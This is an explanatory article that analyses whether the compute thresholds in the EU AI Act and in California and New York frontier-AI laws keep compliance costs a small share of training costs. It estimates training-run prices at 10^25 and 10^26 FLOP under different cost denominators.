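# Compliance cost as a share of training cost for AI models above compute thresholds

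## Why would a compute threshold keep compliance costs small?

Several artificial intelligence laws apply their strictest duties only to developers of models trained with a very large amount of computation. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the California and New York laws. The duties can include testing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents to a government office.

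The usual argument for a compute threshold is that more computation tends to yield a more capable model, which can do more harm. A second argument is that training above the threshold is so expensive that any company the law covers can comply for a small fraction of what it is already spending, while startups and universities never come near the threshold. This second argument depends on the cost of compliance divided by the cost of development, or "cost share". The cost share can be below 1 percent or above 10 percent, depending on which expenses are counted as compliance and which as development.

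### What the thresholds count

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts by repeatedly running data through the model. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step in training, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply, or above which regulators presume they apply.

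Training compute is measured in FLOP, a count of operations, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed chip makers quote for their hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled; a chip's FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of what became the state's current law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, mixes the two up. It gives an earlier bill's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", which would describe a data center rather than a model.

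Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common data-center chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week, and 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000. Real runs last longer and use newer chips, and no run keeps its chips at full speed. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

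Developers run small experiments and abandon some attempts before the final training run, which produces the model they release or refine further. Estimates of training compute usually cover only pre-training, the main phase of that final run, but the legal definitions include more. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training on new data) and generating synthetic data. New York's definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), add the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually took about 1 percent as much compute. Under any of these approaches, the total excludes salaries and data purchases, which are a real part of development costs, so two developers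 with identical FLOP counts can spend very different amounts.

### The premises and the formula

Defenders of thresholds tend to state the money argument in a sentence. Written out, it needs three premises:

1. Training cost rises with training compute, so a run with ten times the operations costs something like ten times as much.
2. Compliance cost is mostly fixed. It stays about the same whatever the size of the model or the company.
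3. Developers below the line owe nothing under the threshold rule.

If all of these conditions hold, a legislature can always set the compute threshold high enough that every company above it pays only a small share of its development cost on compliance, and everyone else pays nothing.

Some compliance costs do seem to be fixed. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write and publish a framework explaining how they assess and address catastrophic risks and how they protect the model's parameters from theft, and to review it every year. Lawyers, managers and safety staff do this work, and it takes them roughly as long for a $50 million model as for a $5 billion one. Other costs, such as security, grow with the developer, since a bigger operation has more machines and people to watch. Some charges fit neither description well. Under the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, which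 rewrote New York's law, the state will divide the running costs of its oversight office among the large developers, so what each company pays depends on the office's budget and the number of developers sharing it.

Compliance cost includes only the money a developer would not have spent without the law. This definition greatly strengthens the argument that a threshold keeps costs small, though less so for newcomers. The preamble to New York's rewritten law records that major developers had already adopted published safety frameworks as an industry practice. To the extent that this is true, the duty to publish one costs those developers very little. A young company that has just trained its first very large model may have no framework, no incident process and no one whose job it is to write either, so all of that spending would count as compliance cost. It is also likely to have the smallest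 development budget of any company above the threshold.

The cost share is then:

cost share = (fixed cost + scaling cost) / development cost

Suppose compliance costs $1 million whatever the size of the training run, and development cost includes only the computing bill for the final run. Compliance would then equal 100 percent of development cost for a $1 million run, 10 percent for a $10 million run, and 1 percent for a $100 million run. Including staff and experiments in development cost would lower all three shares.

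If compliance has a fixed cost of $1 million plus a cost equal to 2 percent of development cost, the total is 102 percent of development cost for a $1 million model, 12 percent for a $10 million model and 3 percent for a $100 million model. For a $1 billion model, the total is 2.1 percent, and the fixed cost accounts for only 0.1 percent. A high enough compute threshold therefore makes fixed costs negligible for every developer above it, but costs that grow in proportion to development cost remain the same share however high the threshold is.

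A legislature could also run the formula backward. Suppose it wants no covered developer (no company subject to the threshold rule) to pay more than a certain target share. Then the cheapest run above the line has to cost at least

fixed cost / (target share − scaling rate)

where the scaling rate is scaling cost as a fraction of development cost. With a $1 million fixed cost and a target of 2 percent, that is $50 million if nothing scales and $100 million if the scaling rate is 1 percent. If the scaling rate is 2 percent or more, no line is high enough. The calculation also shows whose share matters. Google's will be tiny under nearly any assumptions, so citing it proves little. The company to check is the one that has only just crossed.

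### Who has made the argument

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI and other research institutions, list "cost-tracking" among six properties that make training compute a good trigger for regulation. Models that cost more to develop use more compute, so a compute threshold spares smaller actors and picks out those with the most resources. In their example, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 costs about $7 million. They assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and they leave out staff and all computing beyond pre-training.

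The example applies the same price to both runs, so their costs are proportional to compute by construction. It therefore illustrates the premise that cost tracks compute but doesn't test it. This matters little, because there is little doubt that more chip time costs more money. A legislator can infer from the premise that companies above the threshold are rich, but still needs to know how much the duties cost to estimate compliance cost as a share of training cost.

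Heim and Koessler argue that because compute is only a crude proxy for risk, a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter. It should trigger the less costly and less final requirements, which are to notify the government, evaluate the model and assess its risks. Most of the expensive safeguards should wait until tests have shown what the model can do, and stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. Their proposal keeps compliance costs small by design, so a legislature that attaches heavier duties to the same threshold cannot rely on their conclusion about burden.

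*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes much the same case and reports that only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, compared with more than 200 by the time of the article. A threshold at that level would have burdened many developers, as well as regulators, over models that had not posed extreme risks. The cost argument therefore supports only high compute thresholds.

Belfield, at the University of Cambridge, makes the strongest claim, reasoning that an organization's capacity to undergo regulatory scrutiny probably grows with its resources, and so "compliance costs would be a small fraction of the overall cost of development." Belfield gives no figure or source for this. The claim relies on a forecast that frontier runs will soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, and that only a few companies will be able to attempt them, each once or twice a year.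 Even a fixed compliance cost of $50 million would be only 0.5% of the cost of a $10 billion run.

Belfield acknowledges that the argument assumes progress will keep coming from ever larger training runs. If scaling stopped producing better models, or better algorithms let small groups reach the frontier, the proposals would lose much of their motivation. The forecast also assumes that the threshold will rise over time so that it continues to cover only a handful of systems.

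I am more doubtful about the numerator, the compliance cost, if the claim is meant to cover everything on Belfield's list of next steps. The list starts with risk assessments before training, and there is a decent argument that these add little cost, since companies already assess risks when they plan a run. But it goes on to audits of data centers, possible government approval of individual runs, and eventually security strong enough to keep out the intelligence services of hostile states. Belfield reports that no company had reached even the third of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. Almost none of the cost of getting from there to the fifth level is money that companies were already spending, and there is little reason to think that this cost is fixed.

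The political version of this argument appeared in California in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, assess their models before release and submit to outside audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that June, calls the requirements "not onerous", mainly because they would apply only to models that used more than $100 million of computing power. The staff also noted that the risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do, and that the duty to build in a shutdown capability covered only models under a developer's own control. The analysis does not estimate compliance cost as a share of training cost.

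Opponents disputed the size of the fixed cost. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the duties vague and sometimes technically infeasible, and argued that the resulting legal uncertainty would raise compliance costs. It gave no figure either. The uncertainty argument is a fair objection to treating compliance as a few weeks of document drafting, because a company that cannot tell what its duties are will buy more legal advice and testing than the law strictly requires.

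Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) answered a related complaint, that the bill would hurt startups and academics, by pointing out that it essentially did not apply to them. That answers the complaint for developers who stay below the compute threshold. It is a weaker answer to the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had warned about substantial upfront investment for new model developers. The compliance cost share is still in question for a new developer with enough funding to cross the threshold.

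### Where the law draws the lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set the first compute threshold in American policy at 10^26 operations and required reporting to the federal government above it. President Trump revoked the order, and the thresholds that matter now are in European and U.S. state law.

| Law | Compute line | Money test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
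| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | None | In force; the European Commission can change the line |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Computing cost above $100 million | Vetoed on September 29, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Above 10^26 FLOP, with a separate route for distilled models | Computing cost above $100 million per model; "large developer" status above $100 million in total | Repealed and replaced in 2026 |
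| New York RAISE Act, 2026 text | Above 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The EU AI Act kept its compute threshold through a recent round of amendments. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, still presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act has no additional spending threshold, so only the compute threshold can keep compliance costs to a small share of training cost. On Heim and Koessler's low estimate of $7 million for a run at 10^25 FLOP, a fixed compliance cost of $1 million would be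 about 14 percent of the compute cost. At 10^26 FLOP, it would be 1.4 percent.

In the United States, SB 1047 and the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally based their money tests on compute spending, which is the denominator of the cost share, or at least its largest visible part. SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both the compute threshold and $100 million in computing costs, so a $1 million fixed cost could never exceed 1 percent of that model's computing bill. The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, in the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B*, applied the label "large developer" only to those who had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) gives the accompanying definition of a frontier model, which has its own $100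 million test.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the 2026 amendment replaced both spending tests with the revenue test that California already used, which counts a developer's affiliates as well as the developer. Revenue is evidence of a developer's ability to pay, not of what its model cost.

Smaller companies that pass 10^26 FLOP still have some obligations in both California and New York. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Only large developers have to publish a framework, provide summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and report regularly on internal use. The fixed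 cost of compliance therefore differs between the two tiers, and a single figure for "compliance with SB 53" will be wrong for one of them.

New York's RAISE Act is close to taking effect. Registration for large developers opened in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, which starts in 2027; *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups it with those of California and New York. A developer that operates in all three states will face several sets of filings. Where the duties match, one document can serve more than one state, so the fixed cost does not rise in proportion to the number of states.

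### How the argument can fail

The argument fails if compliance costs are not fixed. Evaluations can take more work as models gain abilities, and protecting a model against theft gets more expensive as the model becomes more valuable to steal. Some costs are fixed per model rather than per company. For example, California and New York both require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Such costs stay low if a company does one or two frontier runs a year, as Belfield describes. A company that releases models more often pays them more often, and some of those releases may involve far less new training than the original model did.

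The argument that a compute threshold keeps compliance costs small also fails if reaching the threshold becomes cheap. A threshold set in FLOP stays fixed while the price of a FLOP falls. For machine-learning chips, Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years in price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys. If that pace carried through to the price of training, the computing cost of a training run at the threshold would halve every 2.1 years, and any fixed compliance cost would double as a share of it. They conclude that falling prices bring more and smaller companies into scope and increase the burden on them.

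Raising the threshold would help keep the cost share small, but better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to *lower* it if the purpose is to catch dangerous models. A regulator who adjusts only the compute threshold cannot fully satisfy both concerns. SB 1047's separate dollar test protected the cost share from falling prices, which Brookings gives as the reason for adding it. The Assembly committee's staff noted that if a 10^26 run came to cost less than $100 million, the bill would no longer cover it, however dangerous such models had turned out to be, until the legislature changed the dollar figure.

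Finally, the company that has to comply may not have paid for the original training. The reasoning so far has assumed that it did. A downstream modifier, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise changes someone else's model, has paid only for the change. The final text of SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model itself once the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At that point, a $1 million fixed compliance cost is 10 percent of what the modifier has spent, compared with 1 percent at the bill's main $100 million threshold. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises the same problem at lower levels of spending. New York's 2025 text counted a distilled model as a frontier model from $5 million of compute, although a company that had done only that would have been well below the $100 million threshold for a "large developer".

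## What does it cost to train a model at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP?

Renting the chips for a final training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $165 million at March 2026 contract prices, and a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $16.5 million. Developers who can train in a lower-precision, 8-bit number format pay roughly half as much. These figures cover only chip time for the final run, and companies can spend several times that on experiments and abandoned models. Compliance cost is a smaller share of training cost when that spending is included, so it helps to know what each estimate of training cost covers.

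### From operations to dollars

Cloud companies rent AI chips by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. To price a run, divide its FLOP by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour, then multiply by the hourly price:

rental cost = FLOP / (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu (2026) use this formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI. Chip speed is the peak number of operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or other chips.

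Chip speed is easy to get wrong. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. Clark points out in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that this figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut for skipping zeros that generally doesn't help in training, so the usable peak is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. That is consistent with the 989 trillion Denain and Wu use for 16-bit arithmetic, since the chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. For 8-bit training, however, Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 trillion, which would make the estimated cost of an 8-bit run about 30 percent higher than with Clark's figure.

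With 16-bit arithmetic, 40 percent utilization and a price of $2.35 an hour, the calculation for 10^26 FLOP is:

1. 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.40 = 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second in practice.
2. 3.96 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.42 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour.
3. 10^26 / (1.42 × 10^18) = about 70 million chip-hours.
4. 70 million × $2.35 = about $165 million.

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 32,500 chips running for 90 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of the chip-hours. In 8-bit arithmetic at Clark's speed, the larger run costs about $82 million and the smaller about $8.2 million.

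A compute threshold counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, even though 8-bit operations cost less. At these prices, a 10^26 FLOP run would have exceeded the $100 million spending threshold in California's SB 1047 if the developer trained in 16-bit, but not in 8-bit.

The hourly price of $2.35 comes from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which tracks one-year H100 contracts by surveying more than 100 market participants a month. Most large rentals are private deals, so posted prices are a poor guide. The same contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025, and at that price a 10^26 FLOP run would have cost about $119 million. Although the H100 dates from 2022, SemiAnalysis reports that it can still be the best value for training. A one-year price also suits a company that has only just crossed the threshold, since smaller labs mostly sign for one to three years, while the largest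 sign for four or five.

Utilization is the least certain input. Clark assumes 40 percent for a developer who has worked hard on efficiency, and notes that Google claimed about 46 percent for PaLM. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, partly because they model the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. They also consider prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million.

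Reinforcement learning costs even more per operation. The model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, and generating text uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5 to 20 percent for it in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If a developer spends a fifth of its 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization and the rest on pre-training at 40 percent, the cost rises from $165 million to $264 million for the same FLOP count. New York's law explicitly counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so a developer could well reach it with a mix like this.

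### Why earlier estimates are lower

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed 8-bit arithmetic, 40 percent utilization and $2 an hour, which gives $6.94 million for 10^25 FLOP and $69.4 million for 10^26. Clark multiplied both by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and "general screwups", giving the better-known figures of about $10 million and $100 million. The $165 million estimate is higher than Clark's unadjusted $69.4 million almost entirely because it assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which doubles the cost, and a higher hourly price. With Clark's allowance for failures, it would be nearly $250 million.

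Heim and Koessler's estimates of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26 resemble Clark's unadjusted figures, but they used a price of $1.80 per chip-hour. At that price, $70 million buys about 39 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to sustain about 7.1 × 10^14 operations per second to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is 72 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is implausibly high, or 36 percent of its 8-bit peak, which is ordinary. Their estimate is therefore plausible only for 8-bit training, and it includes no allowance for failed runs.

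| Estimate | Arithmetic | Utilization | Price per chip-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | 8-bit (inferred) | 36% (inferred) | $1.80 | $7 million | $70 million |
| Clark, before failures | 8-bit | 40% | $2.00 | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| Clark, with failures | 8-bit | 40% | $2.00 | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| March 2026 price | 8-bit | 40% | $2.35 | $8.2 million | $82 million |
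| March 2026 price | 16-bit | 40% | $2.35 | $16.5 million | $165 million |

Some developers train in 8-bit. Clark gives Inflection as an example, and Denain and Wu found one such model, MiniMax-M2, among those they priced. Denain and Wu assume 16-bit unless the developer states otherwise, which seems the safer assumption for a company new to runs of this size.

The higher estimate somewhat strengthens the case for the EU's threshold, because a fixed compliance cost of $1 million is 6 percent of a $16.5 million run, compared with 14 percent of Heim and Koessler's $7 million. Six percent is still hard to call negligible, and Clark expected the 10^25 threshold to cover more companies than European regulators anticipated. Many developers had already spent over $10 million on a run, including, Clark guessed, France's Mistral, but very few had spent $100 million.

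### Four possible denominators

The rental price of the final run is the easiest denominator to check, because anyone can recompute it from a FLOP count and a market price. Using it shows how much a law adds to the cost of producing one particular model. The rental price is also the actual cash cost for a company that rents its chips, as MiniMax does for all of its research, but not for a company that owns them.

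For owners, the better measure is hardware depreciation plus energy. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, start from the purchase price of a chip with its share of the server and network. They assume that the chip loses value as better ones appear, at a rate that leaves it worth about 72 percent of its price after a year. The cost of a run is the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

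depreciation ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

Their assumption implies that chips lose value at a yearly rate of 0.32, which over 8,760 hours comes to about 37 cents an hour for every $10,000 of chip value. If a new chip with its share of the server and network costs $40,000, an illustrative round number, the 70 million chip-hours of a 16-bit run at 10^26 FLOP use up about $103 million of hardware value.

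Cottier and colleagues add the cost of electricity, which they calculate by multiplying chip-hours by each chip's power draw, the data center's overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the local price of energy. Across the models they studied, energy averaged 9 percent of the combined cost, chips 44 percent, the rest of the servers 29 percent, and the network between servers 17 percent. With energy at 9 percent, the illustrative run costs about $114 million.

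"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimates that GPT-4 cost $40 million on this measure and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Its estimates from cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, which it considers too high for frontier developers because they usually own their hardware or have private deals. That judgment depends on chips losing value on schedule, and in early 2026 they were not. SemiAnalysis found companies renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had signed two or three years before. When rental rates hold steady like this, an owner who uses chips for training gives up rental income that the depreciation formula leaves out.

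Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of developing four models from first experiment to publication: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, and added the cost of research staff. For GPT-4, hardware depreciation rose to $90 million. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total counting company shares given as pay, and roughly 20 to 33 percent without them. The staff figures are uncertain because, for most of the models, Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much time each listed contributor had spent on the project. Their median guess was 20 percent, and OpenAI listed 284 contributors for GPT-4. The totals leave out data purchases and most data center infrastructure.

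The denominator could instead be the purchase price of the whole cluster, which is far larger because the chips remain useful long after one run ends. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times their figure for depreciation and energy. They recommend purchase prices for judging the barrier to entry and the financial risk of building a model. A drawback of using the purchase price is that the cost share then depends on how fast the developer trains. Finishing the same run in half the time takes twice as many chips, which doubles the denominator although the run uses the same number of chip-hours. The Future Society, a nonprofit, uses a cluster price in its estimate of what the AI Act's duties cost. Current clusters can be far more expensive than GPT-4's. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data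 center at $38 billion.

Yearly spending on research and development is the broadest of the common denominators. It includes scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu compared it with spending on final runs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. For the Chinese companies, they took research compute spending from documents published before the companies listed their shares in January 2026. They then estimated the cost of the final runs for models each company released over a year-long period starting one quarter later, since developers pay for computing some months before a release. The OpenAI numbers come from an earlier Epoch estimate.

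| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs were a minority of research computing at all three companies. The exact shares are much less certain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy ideas that others have already tested. This was true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai.

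These shares imply that total research computing costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, well above the factor of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used. Cottier and colleagues estimated the compute used to develop one model, based on projects from 2020 to 2022 such as GPT-3 and OPT-175B, whereas Denain and Wu divided a company's entire research computing bill, including basic research and dead ends, among the models it released. Denain and Wu also measured dollars rather than operations, and research jobs tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

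The table below applies all four denominators to the same illustrative 16-bit run. It assumes 40 percent utilization, 90 days of training, the March 2026 rental price and new chips at $40,000 each. The last row assumes the developer does one such run a year and spends the same fraction of its research computing on it as OpenAI or MiniMax did.

| Denominator | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | $1 million as a share at 10^25 |
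|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price of the final run | $16.5 million | $165 million | 6% |
| Depreciation plus energy | $11 million | $114 million | 9% |
| Purchase price of the cluster | $130 million | $1.3 billion | 0.8% |
| Yearly research computing | $73 million to $172 million | $730 million to $1.7 billion | 0.6% to 1.4% |

The same $1 million can therefore be 9 percent or 0.6 percent of "the cost of training" for one company in one year. The sensible rule is to match the denominator to the expense. The cost of testing a model before release should be divided by the cost of that model. The salary of someone who maintains the company's safety framework all year should be divided by yearly research and development spending, including staff as well as computing. The purchase price of a cluster, which is used for several years and many purposes, matches neither expense, but it would suit a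 one-time setup expense such as securing a new data center.

### What frontier companies spend now

The largest developers spend so much more than these amounts that the choice of denominator hardly matters for them. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends the price of a 10^26 run about every day and a half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion.

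Those totals include inference, the running of finished models for customers. Inference is a cost of selling a model rather than developing it, so it should come out of the denominator. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's 2025 computing costs were $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference, which makes research about 60 percent. Epoch calls the estimate somewhat speculative because it relies on press reports of Anthropic's projections and derives the inference cost from a reported profit margin. Company filings provide firmer numbers for the smaller developers. Research made up 79 percent of combined research and inference computing costs at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95 percent at Z.ai in the first half of the year.

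Anthropic's 60 percent figure may well be out of date, because its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost four times its revenue for all of 2025, and the cost of serving customers grows with sales. But even if research took only 25 percent of its computing spending that quarter, it would come to about $2.5 billion, enough to rent the chips for 15 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Total operating expenses are a worse denominator. Anthropic's were $17.5 billion for the quarter, including $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). They also included $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on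 $5bn of short-term compute*). The same training run can therefore cost Anthropic quite different amounts depending on which contract supplies the chips.

### Who does the counting

The developer is the first to count a model's training compute. Under the AI Act, for instance, it has to report its own model to the European Commission. How it counts that compute can therefore determine whether the law applies at all.

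*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting work that contributes to a model outside its own training run, such as producing data or training the "teacher" model for distillation. It also recommends counting the versions a developer trains and discards when it keeps only the best one. Otherwise, the paper argues, developers will move spending into whichever activities are exempt. It gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which its Chinese developer reported had cost less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that served as V3's teacher.

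Casper and colleagues criticize guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, which recommend counting only end-to-end training and excluding discarded branches and repeated computations. The Forum's approach has some merit, since one run is much easier to count and audit than everything that contributed to the model. Casper and colleagues accept that gray areas will remain, such as basic research that later feeds into several models. They would let developers estimate when exact numbers are unavailable, provided the developers file an itemized report that an auditor can check.

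A narrow count helps a developer stay below the threshold and owe nothing. If the developer is above the threshold, the same count shrinks the denominator of the cost share and makes compliance look more burdensome. A company therefore has reason to prefer a narrow count in both cases, and a defender of the law has reason to prefer a broad one.

Casper and colleagues would allow two exclusions. A developer could leave out open models and datasets obtained free from others, because everyone has access to them and their true cost is often impossible to trace. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, regulators could still count anything the same developer had released within, say, the previous six months. A developer could also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests or testing it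 for national security dangers, so that the count does not penalize safety work. This second exclusion also helps in calculating the cost share, because a safety test run because of a law is a compliance cost and belongs in the numerator. Including it in development cost as well would make the share look slightly smaller than it is.

Their count still understates the full development cost because it omits staff and hardware purchases. They also point out that a developer can trade money against compute, by choosing between expensive data written by people and cheap machine-generated data that takes a lot of computation. They therefore want a law to apply when a developer crosses either a cost threshold or a compute threshold. SB 1047 required both, so a developer could avoid it by staying under one. If crossing the compute threshold is enough, however, the law could cover a developer that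 has spent less than $100 million.

Regulators also need a way to check what developers report. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two methods of estimating training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies chip-hours by chip speed and utilization, as in the rental calculation but without the price. The parameter-based method uses the model's design. The usual rule of thumb for a standard language model is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. More complex architectures are harder to estimate. If the two methods disagree, a regulator has reason to question the developer. Erben and colleagues also discuss monitoring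 large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers, which could help uncover training runs that a developer never declared.

They propose that a developer should notify the Commission when it commits resources to pre-training, and they ask for clearer guidance on how certain it must be by then that the model will cross the threshold. At that stage, a developer can estimate the planned FLOP fairly well from the sizes of the model and its training data. It knows much less about the final cost, which depends on how efficiently the chips operate and how often the training run fails.

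## How small is the share in the most detailed published estimate?

The most detailed published estimate, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), puts compliance at 1.34 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, 0.42 percent at 10^25, 0.22 percent for GPT-4 and 0.07 percent at 10^26. These shares are so low mainly because the memo divides a compliance cost of roughly €1 million per model by the full purchase price of a computing cluster. If renting compute for the final training run costs $10 million at 10^25 FLOP and $100 million at 10^26, the same compliance cost is about 11 percent and 1.5 percent of the rent. Adding a year of staff pay to the rent lowers the shares to about 2 percent and 1 percent.

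The Future Society published the memo in December 2023, just before the final negotiations on the AI Act. The memo estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft of the rules for general-purpose models, because that was the most demanding version under discussion. It also recommends stricter binding requirements than the negotiators were considering, starting at 10^24 FLOP, "with great confidence" that they would not hinder innovation.

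The organization's unit prices don't look slanted toward a small number, although an organization in that position would welcome one. It used San Francisco salaries, which it says are usually two to three times European ones, and it assumed that many models would fail their first outside evaluation. The choice of denominator and the memo's omission of the cost of some duties lower the share.

### What the bill contains

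Internal evaluation is the largest item at most sizes. The Future Society assumes that a company adds five people to its existing testing team for three months. Three are operations and legal officers paid €200,000 a year each. Two are research scientists who attack the model to find its weaknesses, each paid €424,906 a year, the highest salary the organization found in Anthropic's job postings. Three months of pay for all five comes to about €362,500. The Future Society also assumes that the work takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute, so the team needs four months at 10^25 FLOP and 5.33 months at 10^26.

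The memo lists its assumptions for outside evaluation separately, but they reduce to one formula, which reproduces its figures:

outside evaluation = expected number of evaluations × (months × €62,000 + €30,000)

The €62,000 is the cost of one month of evaluation. It includes ten expert-days at $3,000 each, or about €28,000, and €34,000 for one and a half of the developer's staff to support the evaluators. The €30,000 is a flat charge for the evaluator's other costs. The Future Society based it on the price of safety approvals in other industries, which ranged from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products.

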